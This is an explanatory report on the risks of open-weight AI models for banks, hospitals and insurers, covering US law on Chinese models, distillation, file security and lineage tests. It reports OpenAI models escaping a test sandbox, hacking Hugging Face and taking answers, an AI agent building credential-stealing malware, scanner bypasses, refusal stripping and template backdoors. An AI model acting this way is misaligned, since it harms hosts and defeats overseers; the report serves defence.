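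New versions might also stop coming. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights but has not decided how open it wants to be. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for "security and controllability". Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead to a crackdown. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. If releases stopped, a bank would get no more improvements or fixes from the developer, so it would be wise to test a replacement well before it needs one.

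### What American law restricts

No general federal ban stops private banks, hospitals or insurers in the United States from running Chinese weights. The restrictions in force are narrower, and some are easy to misread.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, publishes the GLM models and has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025. The list is an export control, so anyone who wants to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence. The listing does not in itself forbid anyone to use what Zhipu has published, so a bank can download and run GLM without breaching it. The bank could get into difficulty if it sent Zhipu unpublished software or technical data, such as a private fix for a fault in the model.

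Treasury sanctions would be much more serious. If the Treasury put a developer on its list of blocked persons, Americans generally could not deal with the developer at all, including by accepting its goods or services. It is unclear whether a bank could keep running weights it had already downloaded. American sanctions law exempts some "informational materials", but whether model weights qualify is untested.

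*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as writing in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". On November 18, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post reported that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. That is a fair description of the private market, but it omits Zhipu's placement on the Entity List and an order against DeepSeek.

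The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued that order under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It tells federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems, though agencies can ask for exceptions. The order's release date is July 24, 2026, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register on October 20, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses may still use DeepSeek.

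Some regulated institutions are nevertheless affected. The Department of Veterans Affairs is a civilian agency, so its hospitals must comply. Federal contractors need to check their contracts, because standard procurement clauses can prohibit them from using products covered by such an order on government work. Suppose an insurer with a federal contract to process Medicare claims does so using a product built on one of the Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Llama is American, but the product could fall within the order's wording, and the insurer would have to know the model's history to notice the problem.

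State restrictions also apply mostly to government. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and other states have adopted similar rules. These rules do not cover private banks, but they may cover a state university hospital, which should check its state's current restrictions.

Several proposals would go further:

- **The No Adversarial AI Act** would ban all AI models from "foreign adversary" countries from federal systems. It had not passed when its sponsor, John Moolenaar, promoted it on October 19 in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).
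- **A bill to promote American open-source models** would also publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It was moving through Congress in September.
- **A disclosure requirement** would make American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have discussed it, three people told Reuters. As of November 18, it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

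The disclosure plan could affect a private bank soonest, because it would need no ban and perhaps no new law. It is meant to discourage companies from using the models by making disclosure embarrassing. The hard part for a bank would be finding out what to disclose about the models inside its vendors' products.

### What the House committees found and recommended

The joint report of November 20 is the fullest official case for treating origin as a risk. The committees found that American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models is widespread and hard to track. Bot Mutiny reported that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking the committees had reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny read, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies they studied of breaking the law.

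Anysphere's Composer 2 is the most useful case for a regulated buyer. Anysphere sells it as its own model but built it on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original. A bank that asked where its coding assistant came from might have been told "San Francisco" and asked nothing further. The committees worry that companies can adapt a model, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

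Their evidence on risk combines two different problems. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, which would directly affect an insurer that used such a model to write software. They also report that, for an estimated $4,400, someone could cut the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's newest model refuses from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. This is useful to criminals, but a bank that runs the model to summarise documents has no reason to remove its safeguards. The bank's exposure to criminals who do remove them is the same whether or not it uses the model.

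The committees made 12 recommendations. Three of them bear directly on third-party weights:

- **A provenance standard** would establish a common way to record where models come from.
- **An AI bill of materials** would list the models and other components inside a product, much as a list of ingredients does for food.
- **Restrictions on use** would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A narrow waiver process would apply to the federal restrictions.

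The critical infrastructure proposal could be the most important one for banks, hospitals and insurers, because the US government counts financial services (including insurance) and healthcare as critical infrastructure. Its effect would depend largely on which functions count as high-risk, which would probably include payments systems but not tools that draft staff newsletters. The provenance and component proposals would help institutions even if Congress never restricted Chinese models, because institutions need the same information to trace flaws in American models.

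All 12 are only recommendations. The committees also want the United States to build its own open-weight alternative, and The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports a similar appeal in November by two senior House Republicans. An American alternative would probably change what companies use more than a warning would. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always overlook security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

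### Does distillation create a risk for users?

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of training their models on large amounts of output from American ones. The six, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, publish most of the well-known Chinese open-weight models. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly hid the source of the requests by using resellers and a grey market of proxy services. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the concealment and the breach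 of the American companies' terms of use.

Some of the details need caution. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. One of those they list is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after R1. People also disagree about how much of a model's performance distillation explains. Uren reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not think the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 "can be explained away by distillation". Ball had little reason to play the problem down, because the agencies say Moonshot copied OpenAI's models, among others.

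The agencies address their three immediate recommendations to American AI companies and do not tell banks or hospitals to stop using the six developers' models. The risk to a user therefore comes from general law and later government action, and varies with the type of claim.

A contract claim against an ordinary user looks weak. If Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms, Anthropic's complaint is against Moonshot and whoever opened the accounts, but a hospital that later downloaded Kimi was not a party to those terms. A copyright claim would also be difficult, because American copyright protects human authorship and a model wrote the copied text.

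Trade secret law is a greater concern, because under the federal statute a company can be liable for using a secret if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. A public advisory from three security agencies makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know. The American developer would still have to persuade a court that answers it sold to millions of customers contained a trade secret, and that the downloaded weights used it. The risk to a bank seems remote, but the usual open licences offer no compensation if someone sues, so the bank would bear the costs itself.

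The risk is more immediate when a bank itself trains a model on another model's answers, because the bank is a party to the contract governing their use. American developers' terms commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. Before asking Claude to write 50,000 sample customer letters and fine-tuning Qwen on them, a bank should check its own contract, although it is debatable whether a letter-writing model for one bank competes with Claude.

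The agencies also recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copied material is worth less. If a Chinese developer trained a model on the altered answers, any resulting faults could reach a hospital in Ohio that downloaded the model. Someone in the United States would have caused those faults deliberately, without the Chinese developer intending them. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

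Congress has shown more interest in protecting developers than in policing users. A bipartisan bill from October would have the government write guidance on countering distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026). Sanctions remain more important for a bank to watch, because Bessent gave a finding of intellectual property theft as the reason for imposing them.

### The breaches in South Korea

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner call the episode "an early warning". Citing public reports, they say the attacker used an open-source tool for AI-assisted penetration testing (probing systems for weaknesses). The tool was developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model.

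In this account, the attacker ran the model, not the banks. The breaches are evidence that capable open models can help criminals break into financial institutions, but not that installing Chinese weights harmed a bank or that DeepSeek contains a backdoor. A bank that had banned DeepSeek from every computer it owned would have been just as exposed. According to The Korea Times, South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers since February 2025 over worries about data collection and leaks. That restriction could protect government data but did not affect which tools an outside attacker chose.

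The committees have a stronger argument if they mean that freely available hacking ability is dangerous for everyone. That argument concerns which models developers should release, and governments can act on it. A bank's security team can also act on it by fixing known flaws faster and limiting what an intruder could reach. But it is very little help to the department choosing a model for loan summaries.

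Hugging Face relied on GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse the July intrusion, which may count against a blanket ban on Chinese models. Uren opposes a ban partly because such models make it possible to run this kind of analysis privately. A bank that prohibited every Chinese model might want to exempt its incident team or keep another capable open-weight model ready for the same work.

### When the American model is the foreign one

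Location restrictions can also cut off American banks' overseas staff from American models. JPMorgan Chase blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Claude in June 2026, after a similar move by Goldman Sachs in April, according to *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026). A likely reason is that Anthropic has long left Hong Kong off its list of supported locations.

A bank in that position needs a different model for its Hong Kong office. It might choose an open-weight model and run it locally, since no API provider could then cut off access. If the best fit were Qwen, the bank would have a Chinese model in Hong Kong and another model for staff doing the same work in New York. It would need to test both, and American restrictions on Qwen could still apply to the parent company.

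Owning a copy of the weights does not remove every restriction of this kind. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds the usual rights from companies whose principal place of business is in the European Union. A bank in Frankfurt could obtain the files but would have no permission to build on them, while a bank in Chicago could use them. For the Frankfurt bank, an Apache-licensed Chinese model might carry less legal risk than an American one.

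### How much weight should origin carry?

People who want to restrict models by origin point to the example of Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the two companies' network equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The two House committees expect AI models to be even harder to remove, because a derivative model is harder to find than a radio on a cell tower.

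The comparison with network equipment is partly right. Weights are harder to find than a radio, since renamed copies are hard to trace, and other software comes to depend on them. But weights are easier to isolate. Network equipment handles communications directly and needs continuing updates from its maker, whereas an institution can run a model for years without contacting the developer or connecting the model to the outside.

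A better reason to consider origin is that tests can miss problems. The committees say that Chinese models can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Testing can't currently rule out a backdoor reliably, so a buyer has to rely partly on who made the model and what pressures the maker faces. If it could, the developer's nationality would hardly matter. This argument has some force for a bank that lends to defence companies or a hospital that treats officials, because a foreign intelligence service might want those customers' or patients' records, but it is weaker for a car insurer that uses the model to read repair invoices.

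Opponents of restriction argue for testing every model instead. Accidental flaws occur in models from every country, and in US government tests prompt injection also succeeded far more often against OpenAI's open-weight model than against the leading closed models. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). The Chinese Embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology, which it said will "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". Both have interests in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the hardware that runs these models and the embassy speaks for the government under suspicion. Supporters of restriction have interests too. Uren noted that one source told Axios that leading American AI companies or their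 allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months.

Treating every model alike helps catch problems in American models and in products with misleading labels, like Composer 2. But it ignores some real differences. A legal team has to watch for sanctions on Moonshot but not on Amazon. Chinese political rules also predictably affect some answers, so a bank using a Chinese model to assess borrowers in Taiwan should test the model's answers about Taiwan.

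CNAS, a Washington think tank, wants government and industry to build up evidence through testing while the United States acts directly against Chinese developers. It rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. A bank can adopt the evidence-based approach without taking a view on action against developers. It would treat origin as one factor alongside what the model does, what data it handles and what happens if it is wrong. That seems the most defensible approach on the present evidence, provided that the bank writes down what difference origin makes, so that this isn't left to whoever approves the model.

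If a bank hosts Qwen itself to read invoices, the model's Chinese origin might add only a licence check and a quarterly look at the sanctions lists to the assessment. If the bank wanted the same model to prepare credit decisions, it could also require tests of how the model treats politically sensitive borrowers and a replacement ready to use. The bank might rule out Chinese models altogether for federal contract work, where the rules are changing fastest and it could lose the contract over a mistake.

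Avoiding Chinese models also means giving up less capability than it once did. The best American open-weight model was less than three months behind the best Chinese one by Raschka's December measure. A hospital that can accept that gap may reasonably choose the American model and avoid the legal uncertainty. It would gain much less if it avoided running a Chinese model on its own servers by sending patient records to an outside API. The hospital also cannot infer from the developer's country who has handled the files since release.

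## Are the files genuine and free of malicious code?

Whichever country a model comes from, an institution that downloads it should check, before anyone runs it, that the files are the ones the developer published and that opening them won't run untrusted code. Ordinary security tools handle both checks fairly well.

### What a download contains

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and the weights are only part of it.

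| Part | What it does | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Hold the numbers learned in training | Some older formats can run commands on loading; any format can hold a backdoor |
| Configuration | Describes the model's size and structure to the loading software | Can direct that software to custom code |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens and turns tokens back into text | An altered one can change what the model reads or writes |
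| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages in the layout the model expects | Can add hidden instructions, and can run commands if the software handles it carelessly |
| Custom code (some models) | Runs designs that standard software does not support | Can do anything the account running it can do |

Transformers, Hugging Face's loading software, runs a model's custom code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Some new models won't load without it, so engineers may turn it on out of habit. Siddiq and colleagues (2026) studied custom loading code on five model-sharing platforms and called the execution of untrusted code a critical security concern.

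The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a short script that can contain conditions, so someone could alter the template of an insurer's claims assistant to add "recommend payment" whenever a claim mentioned a certain garage. The weights would still be genuine, and the model would be following its instructions. Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so a reviewer can find such a condition.

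### Why some weight files can run commands

For years, developers mostly saved weights with pickle, a storage method built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs system commands, so a malicious file can run harmful code while the model is loading. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training and running models, has refused most such instructions by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Older installations and programs that turn this protection off remain exposed.

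Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that model weights could be loaded without running any code stored in the file. A safetensors file begins with an index that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software reads the index and copies the numbers into memory. The format does not protect against malicious code in other files in the folder or a backdoor in the weights, and a bug in the loading software could still let a malformed file do damage.

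Compressed models often come in another format, GGUF, which packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into a single file. A reviewer can therefore easily check that nothing has changed, but has to extract the template to read it.

### Malicious uploads and what scanners missed

JFrog, a software security company, reported in February 2024 that it had found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. By April 2025 another company, Protect AI, had flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models there. That count includes unusual but harmless files, so it is a poor measure of the number of attacks. Confirmed cases are a tiny share of the millions of models on the site, but one careless download can be enough for an attack to succeed.

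Hugging Face scans uploads and shows the results on its website. One of its scanners, picklescan, looks for dangerous instructions in pickle files, and attackers and researchers have repeatedly found ways around it:

- **February 2025.** ReversingLabs found two models with malicious pickles that picklescan had not flagged. Their uploader had used an unusual kind of compression and broken each file just after the malicious instruction. The scanner stopped with an error, but Python runs a pickle in order and would have reached the instruction first.
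- **March 2025.** Researchers disclosed that picklescan skipped pickle files with unusual file extensions.
- **September 2025.** A further disclosure showed that giving an ordinary pickle a PyTorch extension could also get it past the scanner.

*modelvet*, a free checking tool, lists another bypass with a 2026 identifier. Its developer also says that Hugging Face's download functions don't let a script check whether a file passed the scan. An engineer using a browser may therefore see a warning that an automated system downloading the same file won't receive.

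In the latest known case, an AI agent called ARTEX uploaded a fake version of a small Llama model on November 24, 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarizes JFrog's research. The case involved no flaw in picklescan. The folder contained two malicious pickles, a malicious chat template, and a configuration file that pointed to the attacker's Python code. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers would have blocked the pickles and the template, although some servers process templates without that protection. The Python code would have run for anyone who turned on `trust_remote_code`. It collected passwords and access keys from the machine and posted them to the attacker's Hugging Face page.

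Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model with no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. The case shows that a clean scan is weak evidence of safety when a folder includes code.

### What a hash check shows

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing a single bit of an 800-gigabyte model produces a very different hash. SHA-256 is designed to prevent anyone from making a different file with the same hash.

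To check a download, the institution calculates the file's hash and compares it with the one the publisher gives. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for large files, including on its page for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the hashes match, the institution has the same file that the page lists.

A matching hash does not show who uploaded the files. Anyone who could replace the file on the download page could probably replace the hash too, so a hash from a separate source, such as the developer's own website, is much better evidence that the file is genuine. A mismatch may be due to corruption rather than malware. In a 2025 audit of 2,500 new and trending models, a HackerNoon contributor found 16 downloads that did not match their recorded hashes and attributed the mismatches to corruption.

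### What a digital signature adds

A signature ties the hashes to a named publisher. The main standard for models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the release and lists them all in a manifest.
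2. The software signs the manifest with a private key, which only the publisher should have, and saves the signature in a separate file.
3. The institution recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. The institution confirms that the key belongs to the publisher it expected.

Checking who signed the files is essential, because an impostor can make a valid signature with their own key. The manifest also has to cover every file in the folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates that gets past signatures covering only the weights. According to the paper, signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but open model repositories rarely do this.

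Sigstore, a free signing service, makes it easier to tell who owns a signing key. The publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as a company account, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, so anyone can still check them after the certificate expires. A company can watch the log for releases signed in its name without permission. Google (2025) adds that the log ensures all users get the same model. A dishonest publisher could still sign a special version for one bank, but that signature would also appear in the log.

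A valid signature shows that the files match what the named party signed, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. A developer can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not, and the signature will still be valid.

The party named in a signature may not be the model's developer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates its "Signed" badge with Meta's Llama 3.1. A bank that verifies that copy can confirm NVIDIA published it, but must trust that NVIDIA obtained the right files from Meta. A file signature also helps little when someone else runs the model. As Sharif notes in a draft internet standard, it does not cover the model's outputs, so a hospital using a cloud host cannot tell from the signature which model wrote an answer.

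### How many developers sign their models?

No one appears to have published a count of the leading open-weight developers that sign their releases. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models but labels the feature experimental. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically as developers upload them. Automatic signing would spread the practice quickly, but an attacker who took over a developer's account would presumably get a signature too.

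*modelvet*'s developer describes signing as "essentially unadopted" on Hugging Face, where most institutions would look first. An earlier kind of signature, which covers individual changes to a repository, never caught on there. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found it in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 percent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own check of whether a signature was valid. Institutions should therefore expect to compare hashes for most downloads.

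### Compressed copies break the link

Even a signed release may not help an institution that runs a quantized (compressed) copy, because compression changes every weight file and the signature no longer matches. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything their test required, mainly because the GGUF format has no place to record how the compression program was built.

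Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight compressed files for four Qwen models on standard PC processors once they supplied two small missing details. These were how many bits each group of weights received and whether the program combined a multiplication and an addition into one step, which slightly changes the rounding. In a separate test on one small model, two untampered copies that differed only in this rounding had almost identical perplexity (10.750 and 10.744). A compressed file that doesn't match an attempt to reproduce it may therefore still be untampered.

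An attacker can exploit this ambiguity. Liu and Tsai used a statistical test to try to distinguish rounding differences from tampering, but it missed a small, targeted edit. An institution can avoid the problem by compressing the developer's original release in-house and recording the program and settings used. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the same program on the same machine produced an identical file every time.

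### Could the July 2026 intrusion have altered model files?

These checks took on practical importance when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code through a custom loader and a template in a configuration file. Model folders are risky because of much the same weaknesses. The intruder then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal systems.

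OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that the models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and searched for the test's answers, which they took from Hugging Face's production database. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the activity lasted from July 9 to 13 and reached Hugging Face's source control, the system that stores its code, on July 12.

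Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models. It was more definite about its own software, saying it had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. Neither Hugging Face on July 16 nor OpenAI on July 21 said whether the stolen credentials would have allowed changes to model files. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that someone could still have had write access even if no unauthorized package shipped.

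So the statements don't establish whether the intruder could have altered a model. It probably didn't alter any, because OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and changing someone's weights would not have helped them do that. An institution can check its own copies instead of relying on that reasoning. If it recorded a model's hashes before July 9, it can compare them with those of the files now on the site. Otherwise it can check a signature made with a key that was never on Hugging Face's systems, or compare the files with a copy the developer published elsewhere.

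### An intake procedure

An institution can turn these checks into a short routine for every model it downloads:

1. **Download into quarantine.** Use a machine with no customer data or passwords on it. Let it download from the repository but not upload, because the November malware sent stolen data to Hugging Face itself, a site that many firewalls would allow.
2. **Pin the version.** Every change to a Hugging Face repository has its own identifier. Requesting that identifier instead of the latest version prevents a later change from slipping in.
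3. **Verify the files.** Check the signature against the expected publisher if there is one. If not, compare the hashes with a second source, and record when no second source exists.
4. **Insist on a safe format.** Choose safetensors where possible. If only a pickle is available, convert it on the quarantined machine with a current version of PyTorch. Run a malware scan on the whole folder in either case.
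5. **Refuse remote code.** Leave `trust_remote_code` off and read the chat template. If the model cannot run without custom code, a programmer should read that code before anyone runs it.
6. **Keep an internal mirror.** Copy the approved files to storage that few people can change, and block production servers from downloading models elsewhere. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026) describes start-up scripts that load weights from a company's storage without any check, so servers should compare the hashes again each time they load the model.

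An insurer whose vendor holds the files can't check them itself, but it can ask the vendor for the repository name, version identifier, hashes and the result of any signature check.

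## Which model is this, and what was it built from?

Hashes and signatures can show that a bank has the files a publisher released, but not what the publisher made them from. Lineage is the part of a model's provenance that records which earlier model it descends from. It matters because a derivative model can inherit its base model's flaws, licence terms and legal exposure, and a vendor can easily leave the base model out of its announcement.

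### What buyers of Composer 2 could have known

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, planned to launch its Composer 2 model on March 19, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026). In the launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, the company credited the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run" but did not name a base model. Continued pretraining means further training of an existing model, so a careful reader could have guessed that Composer 2 had a base model, but not whose it was.

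A developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours, VentureBeat reported. Fynn passed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each request, and saw that the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor's executives then confirmed that they had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been a mistake not to say so. The previous Composer model had blocked such interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The discovery therefore depended on both a security oversight and a descriptive name, since Fynn would probably have learned nothing if Anysphere had called the model "composer-2".

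Anysphere has been open about the base model since then. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, after internal tests that included coding knowledge. It continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, then had the model attempt coding tasks and adjusted all its weights according to the results. Dataconomy reported that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base. That figure doesn't show how much of Kimi's behaviour survived, and experiments on whether further training removes a backdoor have had mixed results.

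A bank that reviewed Composer 2 on launch day could have learned the vendor, the price and the test scores. A list of subcontractors might have added Fireworks AI, but not necessarily Moonshot. Fireworks hosted Kimi for Cursor under what Moonshot called an "authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). By the next day the bank could have read the base model's name in the news, but it couldn't have compared the weights itself, because customers reach Composer only through Cursor. Until then, it had no reason to check Kimi's licence. VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor had originally met the licence's attribution terms, though Robinson said the company was following the licence.

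The right answer can also change. Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, told House investigators that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to Constantin (2026), *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. The company now states on its product page, Cursor's *Composer*, that Composer 2.5 is also based on Kimi K2.5. It describes training Composer on real users' interactions and releasing improved versions several times a day.

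### What the paperwork can record

On Hugging Face, weights usually come with a model card, in which the uploader describes the model. The card has a field for the base model, which the site uses to draw a family tree of derivative models. The uploader can leave this field blank or get it wrong.

An AI bill of materials covers a whole product, which may contain several models. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, are designed for software to read. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, maintains CycloneDX, which has had a section for machine-learning models since 2023. The Linux Foundation's SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024. A CycloneDX entry for Composer 2 could name Anysphere as the supplier, list Kimi K2.5 as an ancestor, give the hashes of the Kimi files and include a model card. SPDX can also record a model's ancestors and training datasets. If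 researchers found a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5, a bank that held bills of materials from all its vendors could search them for the name in minutes.

However, the fields about ancestry and training are optional in both formats, so a vendor can produce a valid bill of materials that lists only its own product name. A buyer should therefore specify which fields it expects. The House committees' proposed provenance standard might eventually settle this for everyone.

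The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content, which can also reveal a model's origins. In the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most text. They also state whether they used customer data or text written by AI, and which existing general-purpose model they modified, if any. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

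Anysphere may have to provide such a summary for Composer 2 if it offers the model in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. By Robinson's figure, Anysphere used about three times as much computing as Moonshot used for the original. Anysphere could still argue that a coding model is not general-purpose.

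Even careful paperwork leaves gaps. The EU summary lists sources rather than individual documents, so nobody could use it to find 250 poisoned web pages. Developers often don't name the models whose answers they trained on, especially if the other company's terms forbade it. People who compress or merge models may name the original without giving its exact version. All these documents depend on the honesty and knowledge of whoever wrote them, which is the reason to test lineage directly.

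### Comparing two sets of weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models began from separate random starting points. The test relies on the order of neurons within a layer being arbitrary. A model's weights are random before training, so which neuron ends up with which function is a matter of chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the neurons but doesn't reorder them. If a vendor fine-tuned Llama 2, neuron 17 in a given layer of the vendor's model should still resemble neuron 17 in the same layer of Llama 2.

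For each layer, the test pairs every neuron in one model with a neuron in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the neurons' original order and calculates a p-value, the probability of at least this much agreement if the two models had been trained independently. Finally, it combines the p-values from all the layers.

If a layer had only eight neurons, there would be 40,320 ways to pair them with the eight neurons in another model's layer. Each pairing is equally likely if the models are independent, so the chance that all eight line up in the original order is 1 in 40,320, or about 0.000025. The chance that two such layers both line up is about 1 in 1.6 billion. The models in the main experiment had 32 layers with thousands of neurons each, so related models produce extremely small p-values.

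Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same design as Llama 2's 7-billion-weight version, which gave 210 pairs. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In the comparisons with Llama 2 that they reported, the p-values for its derivatives were too small for the software to represent, while those for independent models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. One derivative, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

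A bank can run this test only if it has the weights of both models. A hospital could use it to check whether an obscure "medical" model it had downloaded was really a fine-tuned Llama, as the model's card claimed. A tiny p-value would confirm the relationship, but a large one would not rule it out, because someone could hide the model's origin by shuffling its neurons without changing its answers.

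Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to deal with shuffling. It compares two sets of weights that belong to the same neurons. Anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test works on models of different sizes, and it showed which layers Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its result isn't guaranteed to be a true p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 independent pairs.

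### Comparing only the answers

An insurer that buys a claims product usually can't see the model's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposed a test that needs only the ability to send prompts. It uses short random prompts with no obvious continuation, since nearly every model would complete "To be or not to" the same way. For each prompt, the tester checks whether the product and the suspected base model choose the same next token. The tester then compares the product in the same way with several control models known not to be its ancestors.

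Suppose the insurer suspects that its product is built on Qwen, and sends 1,000 prompts. These invented results show how the calculation works:

| Model compared with the product | Same next token, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen (suspected base) | 410 |
| Mistral (control) | 250 |
| Llama (control) | 230 |
| Gemma (control) | 220 |

Qwen agrees with the product 41 percent of the time and the closest control 25 percent, a difference of 0.16. The average of the two rates is 0.33, so the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is √(2 × 0.33 × 0.67 / 1,000), or about 0.021. The difference is 7.6 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. Qwen must also agree with the product more often than the other two controls do, and its lead over them is larger. The insurer could be confident that the product resembles Qwen much more than the controls.

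If the vendor had retrained the model so heavily that Qwen matched only 270 times, the difference would be about one standard error and the p-value about 0.15. That is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the insurer couldn't draw a conclusion.

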